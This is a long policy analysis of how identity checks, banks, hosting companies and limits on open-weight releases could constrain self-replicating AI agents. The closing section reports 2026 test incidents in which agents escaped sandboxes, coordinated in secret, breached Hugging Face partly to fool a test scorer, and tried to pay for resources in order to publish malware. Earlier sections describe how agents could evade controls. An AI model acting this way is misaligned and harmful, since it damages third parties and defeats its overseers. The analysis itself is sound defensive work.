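| A risk of terrorist financing | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| Extra payment for confidentiality | 16.6 | Not tested |

Signs of terrorist financing made an untraceable company much harder to get, but signs of corruption made almost no difference. When offered extra money, fewer providers skipped identification completely, though this could be chance, and the share that asked for certified documents fell from 18.9% to 14.2%. Telling providers about the international rules did not help, but mentioning the US tax authority raised the American count from 9 to 13.2.

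Providers in rich countries had the worst record. A customer would have to approach about eight of them on average to get an anonymous shell company, compared with 12 in developing countries and 25 in tax havens. In the US sample, only 10 of 1,722 providers asked for notarised documents. Findley and colleagues infer that rich countries are unwilling to enforce the rule, since poorer ones can afford to. Several countries that regulate their providers had near-perfect records, so the check can work where a government insists on it. In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues analysed 1,639 firms in 176 countries and also found significantly less compliance in rich countries.

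The researchers collected offers but bought nothing, because signing legal documents in a false name would have been a crime. Some providers might have asked for a passport later, so the counts may make untraceable companies look slightly easier to get than they are. Providers that didn't reply were rarely being cautious, since more than 90% of them also ignored a harmless question the researchers sent afterward.

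Most of this also applies to agents, because the whole exercise took place by email. A language model could have written every message, and no provider needed to see the applicant before making an offer.

### The repeat ten years later

The researchers ran the experiment again in 2020 and 2021, after many governments had tightened their laws over the previous decade. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the two rounds.

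| Outcome | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Offer, with certified identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Offer, with weaker identification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Offer, with no identification | 8.7% | 10% |

The count fell from about 11 to about 10, so an untraceable company had become slightly easier to get. Findley and colleagues consider the difference too small to put much weight on. They had also searched for providers more thoroughly the second time, and some of the original firms had closed. It is safer to conclude that ten years of new law brought no visible improvement.

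They also compared the first round with a database of financial regulation in 61 countries and territories. Providers were more careful in places with stricter laws, but the laws accounted for only about a sixth of the differences. Britain and especially the United States did worse in practice than expected from their laws.

Banks are supposed to be the second barrier, because a shell company without an account is of limited use. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) describes how the same team registered 12 real companies, some in places with a reputation for secrecy, corruption or terrorism, and asked 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries for accounts. Signs of terrorist financing led to more refusals and more unanswered requests. Otherwise, the company's profile made almost no difference to whether a bank would open an account,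 and whether it stated revenue of $500,000 or $30 million made little difference. About a third of the replies that asked for documents did not say that the documents had to identify the real owner.

*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) suggests that banks follow habits and standard procedures more than they weigh risk against profit. David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, made a similar complaint in 2019, saying that the preventive measures expected of banks had "a 100% failure rate".

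He was exaggerating, since banks do refuse many customers. But if their refusals have little to do with risk, a company that fronts for a misaligned agent has about the same chance of being accepted as an honest one. The agent can also keep applying for longer than most honest customers would.

### What repeated attempts do to a refusal rate

If each seller refuses an agent with probability r, and the agent tries n sellers whose decisions are independent, the chance that at least one accepts is

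1 − rⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 95% chance of being refused, an agent that tries 20 times will fail every time with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so it has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Refusal rate | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 41% | 88% | Almost 100% |
| 95% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
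| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

In *Global Shell Games*, 8.4% of the emails in the international sample led to an offer of a shell company without identification. At that rate, a customer who sends 20 emails has an 83% chance of getting at least one such offer. The chance would be about 56% in tax havens, and 67% even for customers who showed signs of terrorist financing.

Sharing refusals reduces an agent's chance of getting through more than making each check stricter. Suppose the first seller that refuses an agent puts its details on a list, and every other seller refuses anyone on that list. The agent then gets one real try, and its chance of success stays at 5% however many sellers it approaches. If only 90% of sellers use the list, an agent that approaches 20 of them has a 14% chance of success, and if half use it, the chance is 43%. The list has to cover nearly the whole market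 to be very effective, so a voluntary list among a few large companies would do little.

The agent can escape the list by changing its name. If refusals were fully shared and 95% of attempts were refused, it would use 20 identities on average for each success. At $250 per identity, an invented figure, each success would cost $5,000. In the growth table, adding $5,000 to the cost of opening a copy stopped the population from growing in the starting case. Without sharing, one $250 identity would serve for all 20 tries, and the population would still grow by about 9% a week. A shared list of refusals therefore works mainly by raising what the agent must spend on false identities, and it achieves little if they are nearly free.

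The formula assumes that refusals are independent, but real ones are not. A provider that doesn't ask one customer for documents probably doesn't ask others either, and a careful provider checks everyone. An agent that finds a lax provider can return to it and tell its copies, so only the first copy has to search. If a few providers account for most of the successes, closing or fining them does more than making the careful ones stricter.

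### Registers of who owns what

A register of owners could give the police the information that providers fail to collect. The US Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 to create one. From January 2024, about 32 million companies had to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, 2026). The database was meant for investigators, and sellers could not look up their customers in it.

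The U.S. requirement that companies report their beneficial owners lasted little more than a year. On 2 March 2025 the Treasury suspended enforcement against American citizens and companies. On 26 March it exempted every company formed in the United States, leaving about 20,000 foreign companies still covered, or one in 1,600 of the original number. In August 2026 it made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete what Americans had already reported (U.S. Treasury Department, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law* puts the number of reports at roughly 15 million.

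The Treasury argues that the paperwork cost law-abiding small businesses billions of dollars a year, and that collecting the data indiscriminately gave the police little of value. Two county prosecutors who sued in November reply that the police "cannot know in advance which companies will warrant scrutiny", so the record has to exist before anyone needs it. Without it, they say, investigators must subpoena one bank after another. Their point applies especially to a company that fronts for an agent, which may look ordinary for months. If the agent moves its money quickly, a search that takes weeks will find an empty account.

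Twenty-one attorneys general have also sued, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026). They include those of Delaware and Nevada, two of the states where *Global Shell Games* found providers most willing to sell untraceable companies. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026), it is unclear whether the deletion has begun.

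The Act itself is still law. An appeals court upheld it in December 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision in October 2026, according to Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026). A later administration could therefore restore the reporting requirement, according to National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* (2026). Any deleted reports would be hard to recover. Banks must still ask who owns a company when it opens an account, but FinCEN is legally required to revise that rule too.

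Britain and the European Union built registers of company owners that the public could search. These let a seller check a customer before a sale, but Findley, Gullo and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that nobody verified the entries. The British register listed one owner as Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Britain has since passed the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which requires directors and owners to prove their identity. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that opening the registers to everybody violated owners' privacy, so access in the EU is now narrower.

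Verification would remove the joke entries and most invented people, but it would not catch a real person who lends their name. The national register that Arbel and colleagues want for A-corps would have the same weakness.

### Companies that outlive their owners

Registers also rely on every company having an owner to record. Bayern argues that an American limited liability company could end up with none. Its founder would sign an operating agreement that commits the company to act as a piece of software directs, then leave. The company could still own property and make contracts, but no human would have a share in it or a vote.

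The two main objections are that many state laws dissolve a company that stays without members for a certain time, and that a court might refuse to accept the arrangement anyway. Bayern answers the second in a 2019 essay, arguing that critics overestimate how easily anyone could challenge a structure the statute allows, and that business law has often extended rights to new kinds of organisation. Nobody seems to have tested his argument in a contested case.

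The 2024 reporting rules would at least have required such a company to name its founder and report the change when the founder left, but the current rules require it to report nothing. The practical danger is probably small, though, because an agent has little need for an untested legal structure that a judge might undo. An ordinary company with a borrowed or unrecorded owner would work just as well, and the field experiments suggest that such companies are easy to get.

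### Remote workers with borrowed names

North Korea's remote computer workers are the closest human parallel to a population of hidden agents that earn their own money. They take jobs at American companies under other people's names, and their pay goes to the North Korean state. Their employers think they have hired somebody in the United States. The US Justice Department has prosecuted several people who helped the workers.

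| Defendants | Extent of the scheme | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | More than 100 companies and at least 80 stolen identities | More than $5 million for North Korea |
| Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, in separate schemes | Almost 70 companies together | $1.2 million for North Korea |
| Oleksandr Didenko | Stolen identities, used to get jobs at 40 companies | More than $1.4 million forfeited |
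| Christina Chapman | One of the largest such conspiracies the department has charged | $176,850 in fees for her help |

The first case is from the U.S. Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, and the second is from CyberScoop's *American duo sentenced for hosting laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme* covers Didenko, and Fortune (2025) covers Chapman.

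The income was large compared with what agents have earned so far. It was about $50,000 per company over several years in the Wangs' scheme and about $17,000 in the second case. At the early 2024 price, $5 million would rent 200 H100s for a year. Four jobs at $50,000 each would pay a year's rent on a server with eight H100s, and one copy of a model on that server could work for many employers at once. Reaching METR's threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents would take 50 schemes as large as the Wangs', running at the same time and each bringing in $5 million a year. The agents would also have to be able to do the jobs, which is doubtful, at least for the models of 2025, given the low success rates on freelance work.

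These figures cover only the schemes that prosecutors have found, which may have been unusually careless. They cannot show how many such workers there are or how much North Korea earns from them in total.

The identity checks failed in these cases because the identities were real. A name, date of birth and government number that match the records prove that the person exists, but an employer who sees an applicant only on a screen cannot easily tell whether those details belong to the applicant. Shared refusals would have helped less than in the example above. The Wangs' scheme used at least 80 identities for a little over 100 companies, so exposing one name would probably have led to only a few other employers.

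The local helpers were the schemes' weak point. Employers shipped laptops to what they thought was the worker's home, where a paid helper kept them running so that the worker seemed to be in the country. Every scheme therefore had an American address and a resident whom the police could arrest. The U.S. Justice Department and the FBI created the Domestic Enabler Initiative to go after the people in the United States who make the schemes possible. Knoot and Prince each received 18 months in prison, the seventh and eighth such sentences in five months. Didenko, who sold the identities, received five years.

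An agent that needs an American address, someone to appear in a video interview or someone to sign for a parcel would depend on the same kind of helper. Prosecutors could pursue those helpers without deciding the agent's legal status. The helper may not know that the client is a program. Chapman's clients were already strangers she dealt with remotely, so her daily routine would have changed little if they had been programs.

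### How much criminal money the rules catch

Identity checks are part of a larger system for catching criminal money, and published estimates of its success are very low. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) cites a United Nations estimate that criminals launder between $800 billion and $2 trillion a year. Ronald Pol, in *Anti-money laundering* (2020), estimates that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. He compares about $3 billion recovered each year with $3 trillion in criminal income and more than $300 billion in compliance costs, figures quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021). Older official figures, reported by interest.co.nz, are a little higher, at 0.2% worldwide (United Nations, 2011) and 1.1% in Europe (Europol, the EU's police agency, 2016).

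All of these estimates depend on a guess about the total, which criminals have reason to hide. Replacing Pol's $3 trillion with the United Nations range gives between 0.15% and 0.4%. The estimates differ by a factor of about ten, but none is much above 1%.

The more serious dispute is whether the share of money intercepted is the right way to judge these controls. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, say that the American system "seems far from effective" but that its efficacy is hard to measure. Ferwerda (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, asks whether taxpayers get value for their money. The most important benefit may be the crime that the controls prevent, which an interception rate doesn't count.

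Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals would earn $4 trillion a year if laundering were easy, and that the rules discourage a quarter of this. If authorities recover $3 billion of the remaining $3 trillion, the interception rate is 0.1%, even though the rules have prevented $1 trillion of crime. The rate would also be 0.1% if criminals earned $3 trillion with or without the rules. The interception rate therefore doesn't show how much crime the rules prevent, and neither side in the dispute has a good estimate of that amount.

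Laundering also costs criminals part of their money, even when none is intercepted. Chapman charged for her help, and people who move stolen money take a share. For agents, this cost matters far more than seizures do. In the starting case of the growth table, if authorities seized 1.1% of each copy's income, the population's growth would slow from 10% a week to about 9%. If middlemen took 10%, growth would stop, as it did in the table when income fell by 10%. Agents that steal, and so earn perhaps twice their rent, could pay the middlemen and still grow.

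### Where agents differ from human offenders

Some of this record makes the controls look more effective than they would be against agents. A person who wants an untraceable company has to write the emails and read the answers, which limits how many providers he will try. An agent can write a thousand emails in an afternoon for very little money, and at a refusal rate of 99.9%, a thousand tries have a 63% chance of at least one success. The agent is then limited by the number of sellers. Findley and colleagues found 3,773 firms that sell companies, but far fewer businesses rent out servers with eight H100s. An agent looking for compute would run out of sellers much sooner, and a list shared among sellers would need far fewer members to cover the market.

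The other obvious difference is that the prospect of 18 months in jail may persuade some people not to run a laptop farm but has no direct effect on an agent. A court can only delete the agent or take its money, so deterrence has to act on the people around it. *Global Shell Games* found that American providers became more careful when an email mentioned the tax authority, which suggests that deterrence can work on sellers, at least when the penalty comes from an agency they already fear.

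But having no body is also a handicap for an agent. A human fraudster can visit a bank branch with a forged passport, collect a parcel or meet a client. An agent has to pay somebody to do these things, and each helper is a witness who might inform on it. Checks in person, or by post to a real address, should therefore be harder for agents to pass than for human criminals, whereas checks by email are easier for agents.

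Agents are also worse at waiting. A launderer whose account is frozen can live on other money or get a job, and a patient one can leave the proceeds untouched for years. An agent that runs its own model has to pay for its server every week. It could store its weights and stop, but it would then earn nothing and would need somebody or something to start it again. If a bank holds a suspicious payment for four weeks while it asks questions, most human customers, honest or not, are merely annoyed. A copy in the starting case would need $15,320 in reserve to pay its rent for that long. It could save this much in about 16 weeks if it opened no new copies, and an agent that earned twice its rent could do so in four.

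## Agents that run on open-weight models

An agent can download an open-weight model and run it on a rented server. It has to pay the server bill each week, but it no longer needs a company's permission to use a model. Most rules for AI agents assume that a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs the model and handles every request, but in this case there is no such company.

### What a provider can do

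A model provider has an account for each customer and usually a payment method. It can log the requests from a customer's agent and the model's outputs. It can also refuse further requests, which stops the agent unless the agent can switch to another model.

The US government used this power in June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide, including honest ones.

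The UK AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that a developer who releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, ban users or withdraw the model.

An open model that a commercial host runs for its customers falls between these two cases. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) notes that any company with servers can sell access to an open model, and that Amazon, Microsoft and specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks do so. An agent that buys from a host has an account again, but if the host closes it, the agent can get the same model elsewhere.

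| | Closed model | Open model at a commercial host | Open model on the agent's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has an account for the agent | The developer or its reseller | The host | Only the company that rents out the machine, if there is one |
| Who can log its requests | The developer or its reseller | The host | The agent or its operator |
| Who can stop it using the model | The developer, everywhere | The host, on its own servers | Whoever controls the machine |
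| Who can withdraw the model | The developer | Nobody | Nobody |

Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests or to identify itself, but anyone with a copy of the weights can alter them to remove this behavior without outside approval. If the software around the model adds the identifier instead, the operator can leave it out.

AISI calls refusal training "often easily reversible", and some recent open models refuse little even before anyone reverses it. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking and risky biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

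The habits a developer trains into a model still matter for agents that go wrong by accident. Most owners will never alter a model's weights, and an agent whose owner has died keeps its trained habits unless it retrains itself. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) calls for the United States to make safer open models a national priority. Such models would do little against someone who deliberately builds a rogue agent, but they could reduce the number of agents that go rogue by accident.

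### Agents that fit in a text file

An agent can also spread without carrying a model. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, discusses agents built on OpenClaw and similar frameworks. One OpenClaw agent differs from another mainly in a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, that set its character and instructions. The rest of the software is free to download, and the agent sends its questions to whichever language model it can access. Even with a long history attached, the files are unlikely to exceed a millionth the size of a large model's weights.

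In the essay's harmless example, a woman tells her agent to copy itself to a rented server. While she sleeps, the agent uses her hosting account to create the server, installs OpenClaw, copies its files there and starts a second instance. This becomes dangerous when an agent does it with nobody in charge or after its owner has stopped paying attention. The RepliBench tests had already covered agents that copy themselves without copying a model.

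The essay describes the technical steps as well within the ability of current models. Getting money is harder. Free hosting or an owner's saved card could support a copy for a while, but eventually the copy would have to earn its own money. The essay reports that agents have tried prediction markets, freelance work and new cryptocurrency tokens, mostly without success, and predicts that more will succeed as models improve. People may also help on purpose, and one young entrepreneur is promoting a project to release such agents.

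The author sees four main ways to shut the agents down. Hosts can close their servers, model providers can refuse their requests, financial firms can cut off their money, and technical experts can exploit security flaws in the frameworks. Someone first has to notice the agent, which looks like any other small program that calls a language model. A provider's refusal is only partly effective because the agent can keep its files and switch to another model. The author expects shutdown to be simple in some cases but very difficult when an agent uses an open model on a network of machines with no central host.

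The author compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses and does not expect a threat to civilisation. These agents would run scams, send spam and use up other people's computing power. Viruses can be hard to eliminate, though. In 2021, police from eight countries seized servers and made arrests to stop one called Emotet, but it was spreading again within a year. Replying to comments on the essay, the author put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20%, not counting scams started by people.

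### What the commenters disputed

Some readers thought the author too worried. One, who ran an OpenClaw agent for research, found it expensive and said it rarely acted without asking permission. He expected the danger to become real in six to nine months, once open models matched the closed models of early 2026. Another argued that websites' bot checks still stop most agents, so researchers would see many failed attempts before a success. A third pointed out that cryptocurrency payments are traceable, so a large population of agents would leave a large trail.

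Others thought the author was not worried enough, because an agent that can fall back on a local model doesn't need any provider's consent. The author replied that open models were still bad at long tasks, so the few companies with good enough models would be able to stop the first wave of agents.

One commenter objected that most self-replicating agents would probably be useful trading partners, since fraud and theft make up a small part of the economy compared with trade that benefits both sides. This may well be true of the first agents, but whether it stays true depends on which agents multiply fastest. According to the essay, copies change as they edit their own files, and those best at spreading become more common.

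An honest majority of agents is poor protection unless somebody keeps removing the dishonest ones. The growth table gives a rough idea of how quickly the mix could change. Suppose 99 of every 100 copies trade honestly and grow in number by 10% a week, while the other one steals, earns twice its rent and grows by 69%. The thieves would outnumber the honest copies after 11 weeks. The 69% assumes that every 100 thieving copies start 79 new ones a week and that hosts close ten. To keep the mix constant, hosts would have to close 69, which would cut the thieves' growth to the same 10% as the honest copies'. Victims' complaints would help hosts find the thieves, but probably not that many of them.

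### How far open models lag

The author's reply about long tasks depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures this lag with an index that combines many tests. For each day, it takes the best open model and finds the last date when the best closed model was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. It would be six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one.

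| Measurement | Period or date | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| AISI, hacking tasks | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

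The last figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings. There is no clear trend, since the general lag has grown slightly while AISI's figure for hacking has shrunk. Epoch AI warns that its general estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models on offensive hacking, though ahead of GLM-5.2.

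Long tasks matter most for an agent that has to support itself. AISI ran models through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, completed about as much of the attack as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. On shorter tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The commenter's forecast that open models would catch up with models from early 2026 came true quickly for short tasks and more slowly for long ones. AISI treats the long-task result as weaker evidence, since it has fewer such tests and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of the task.

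These tests measure hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. For ordinary work, the analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that people pay Anthropic for. The claim that open models can't handle long tasks was reasonable in early 2026 but is weaker now.

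A control that works only on hosted models therefore keeps a given ability away from provider-free agents for about four to seven months. If their population grew by 10% a week, a four-month delay would leave it about five times smaller at any later date, and a seven-month delay about 18 times smaller, until something else limited its growth. The delay is useful if defenders use it to fix weak systems, as AISI hopes. Open models also continue to lag as both kinds improve, so a rogue agent running on one would keep competing with firms that have better models, which should hold down its income from honest work.

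Price works against the controls because an agent that loses access to a closed model may find its running costs falling. At the developers' advertised prices for hosted models, AISI estimates that one long hacking test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the last got less far. A server with eight H100s cost $3,830 a week in early 2024, enough to pay for more than 3,200 tests at the DeepSeek price. Price therefore also helps the controls, because buying from a host and keeping an account is much cheaper than running a model alone, unless an agent or group of agents uses an enormous amount of output.

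### Limiting the release of the most capable weights

The best argument for limiting open-weight releases is that they can't be undone, so a government can do very little after one. Only a few developers can train the strongest models, which leaves few release decisions to supervise. If a model stays on its developer's servers, the developer can also require accounts, log use and shut the model off.

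Hedlin notes that most of the capable open models are Chinese, so American limits alone would achieve little. On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding advanced AI to its list of controlled exports. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, the thresholds include two trillion parameters and ranking among the world's top ten models on measures such as performance. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson gave as reasons misuse by non-state actors and the aim of keeping AI under human control. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* reports that the restrictions would not cover access through a hosted service, which would push foreign users towards hosted models. The government took comments until 15 November, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that exporters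 already have to register covered technology before they transfer it.

The draft would probably restrain rogue agents less than its purpose suggests. Running a copy of a two-trillion-parameter model takes about 32 H100s, more than most agents could afford, and smaller models would fall below the size threshold. The ranking rule would only delay a release, because a model leaves the top ten once ten better ones exist. Technology already in the public domain is exempt, and open-source exports could receive automatic licences. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a signal that Beijing can stop the outflow if it wants to. Two months earlier, Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, wrote that China wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them.

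Limits on release also have drawbacks, because open models let people keep their data private and let researchers study a model's insides, as AISI does. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater risk at present is the harm restrictions would do to innovation and liberty. The Manhattan Institute proposes a compromise in which American laboratories would release capable open models on a schedule, after independent risk evaluations, in return for protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. The evaluations could test directly whether a model can support and copy itself, instead of using its size as a stand-in for that danger.

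### Putting the duty on hosts and payment firms

*Personality Self-Replicators* recommends that hosting companies learn to detect servers that call language models often and monitor them for danger signs, and that financial firms consider stricter customer checks on accounts that agents use. These measures would work whichever model the agent runs, including models that anyone can already download. The businesses responsible for them would have known addresses and could stop a server or a payment in minutes.

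Identity checks should slow small agents much more than large ones. Suppose each copy of a small agent spends $50 a week on a cheap server and model calls, earns $60, and must pay a week's costs in advance to start another copy. A hundred copies can then start 20 more each week. If each new copy also needs a false identity costing $250, the invented figure from the shell-company example, they can start only about three. For an agent whose copies each have their own H100 server, the same $250 reduces the number of new copies per hundred from 20 to 19. If hosts close 10% of copies each week, the small agents die out and the large ones keep growing. Small agents could share an account to save money, but the host could then close them all at once. Free hosting without an identity check is the obvious gap, and hosts could close it fairly cheaply.

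The weakness is that these agents are hard to tell from the many ordinary programs that call language models. The essay predicts that it will become very hard to separate acceptable agents from unacceptable ones. The proposed warning sign, calls to a model provider, also disappears when an agent runs its model on the same machine. A host might still notice heavy chip use around the clock, but honest customers who rent expensive chips use them that way too.

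### Accepting the agents and defending against them

Those who would tolerate the agents can argue that capable weights are already public and no government can recall them. If most agents trade honestly, hunting all of them would waste effort and destroy useful services. Governments could instead punish theft and fraud whoever commits them, and use the months of lead time to strengthen banks, software and identity checks. Defenders would usually have better models than the agents they faced. The Cato Institute adds that open models are adaptable and cheap, so more people can use them to find solutions.

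One commenter on the LessWrong essay suggested going further and releasing defensive agents, like an immune system. The essay's author doubted this would work by default, since an agent that spends effort protecting others would lose out to one that only copies itself, and defensive agents could change in harmful ways. It might help to give them signed credentials that expire, so that hosts and model providers leave them alone.

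Defence has to be fast to be worth relying on. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Tolerating agents that run on open-weight models is therefore safest where potential victims can protect themselves quickly, which many small firms and households can't do.

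### What still binds an agent with no provider

Open weights loosen the limits on copying more than on any other step, because neither the developer nor anyone else can stop every download. The limits on the agent's income and money still apply, since customers can turn it away, and banks and stablecoin issuers can freeze what it keeps with them.

Hardware is the strongest remaining limit on these agents, at least for now. Running a trillion-parameter model takes one or two servers with eight H100s each, which an agent would in most cases have to rent from a cloud company that could check its identity and close its account. This limit weakens as smaller models improve. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models from a year earlier or less. An agent that doesn't need the latest abilities could run on a home computer, where no cloud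 company would see it. The computer's owner could switch it off without consulting a register or a court, but only if they knew it was there.

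## The 2026 incidents in which agents entered outside systems

Between January and July 2026, agents entered computers without the owners' permission at least five times. All of the agents were taking tests of hacking ability, and the testers had turned off the filters that normally block such behaviour. The testers also paid for the computing power, so none of the agents had to earn money to keep running. The three main episodes involved OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

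### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report on the first episode describes tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model in an environment that was meant to have no internet access. From 8 July, agents found a way onto the internet and came across login credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and flaws in the site's systems to run commands on 41 of the workers that handle its datasets. They also took internal credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories. The unreleased model did most of the damage.

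METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's chronology of the attack mentions no purchase or payment.

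Wijk, one of the three investigators, had argued in 2024 that rogue agents could be hard to shut down completely. The three spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and let OpenAI remove non-public information. They did not check OpenAI's account of what the agents took from Hugging Face.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Three days later, an alert about OpenAI's network led OpenAI staff to files that the agents had stored in a stranger's account at another company. The files included Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same stranger's account in their records. The companies used ordinary logs to connect their findings on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

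An agent ID attached to the requests would have let Hugging Face contact OpenAI as soon as it noticed the intrusion. But the agents were logging in as other people, so they had no reason to attach one, and anyone tracing the logins would first have found innocent users. Chan and colleagues want each ID to be cryptographically tied to one holder. Protecting ordinary logins the same way would have made the exposed credentials useless to the agents. That might have prevented the first step, unless the agents could open accounts of their own, but it would not have fixed the flaws they used afterwards.

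Identifiers might have helped more inside OpenAI. Many test runs used the same credential for the internal software store through which the agents first exchanged messages. OpenAI's staff could have seen more easily which agent was writing to which if each had had a separate identifier. But revoking the identifiers one at a time would have been slow, because an agent that found a credential posted it for the others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by joining experiments to gain information for the group. Arbel and colleagues' twins, who care only that one of them succeeds, behave the same way, and penalizing one agent would not deter such a group.

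OpenAI also missed warnings that it could have acted on without any identifiers. On 27 June, its staff traced odd network traffic to the agents' message exchange, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents overloaded the software store, and the next day OpenAI took it offline and revoked their credentials. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had found another way to exchange messages. The overload partly supports Ngo's argument that larger groups of agents are easier to detect, though OpenAI took another two weeks to understand what it had detected.

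OpenAI held every copy of the research model and still needed time to shut them all down. Its staff had reported all work with that family of models stopped by 23 July, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version.

### Anthropic's models and the phone number

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar behaviour in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left them connected.

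In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In a fifth run, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the target as real. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also broke into a real website during an Irregular test, again because it shared its name with a fictional company.

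The remaining run is the most relevant to financial controls. Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get the email address. After failing to find a free number, it tried to pay for one. Anthropic added in a September follow-up that the model had tried to use credentials for online payment processors and had looked for cryptocurrency.

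After both attempts failed, the model found a free, disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Its package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials leaked from that system to get into the company's database.

The payment obstacle delayed the model somewhat, though its attempts may have failed only because it found no money to spend. Like any check that an applicant can retry, PyPI's list of blocked email services was weak because the model needed only one service that was not on it. PyPI's security systems shortened the incident by automatically removing the package. An identity check on new publishers might have prevented the incident, but it would also have applied to volunteers who give their software away.

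This run is also a small test of the instrumental convergence thesis. Nobody had asked Mythos 5 to make money, but it looked for some as soon as money would have helped with its task, as Omohundro and Bostrom would expect. It stopped looking once it found a free alternative, which fits Gallow's point that an agent with a short task has little reason to hoard. Anthropic found no evidence that any of its models had goals beyond the assigned task.

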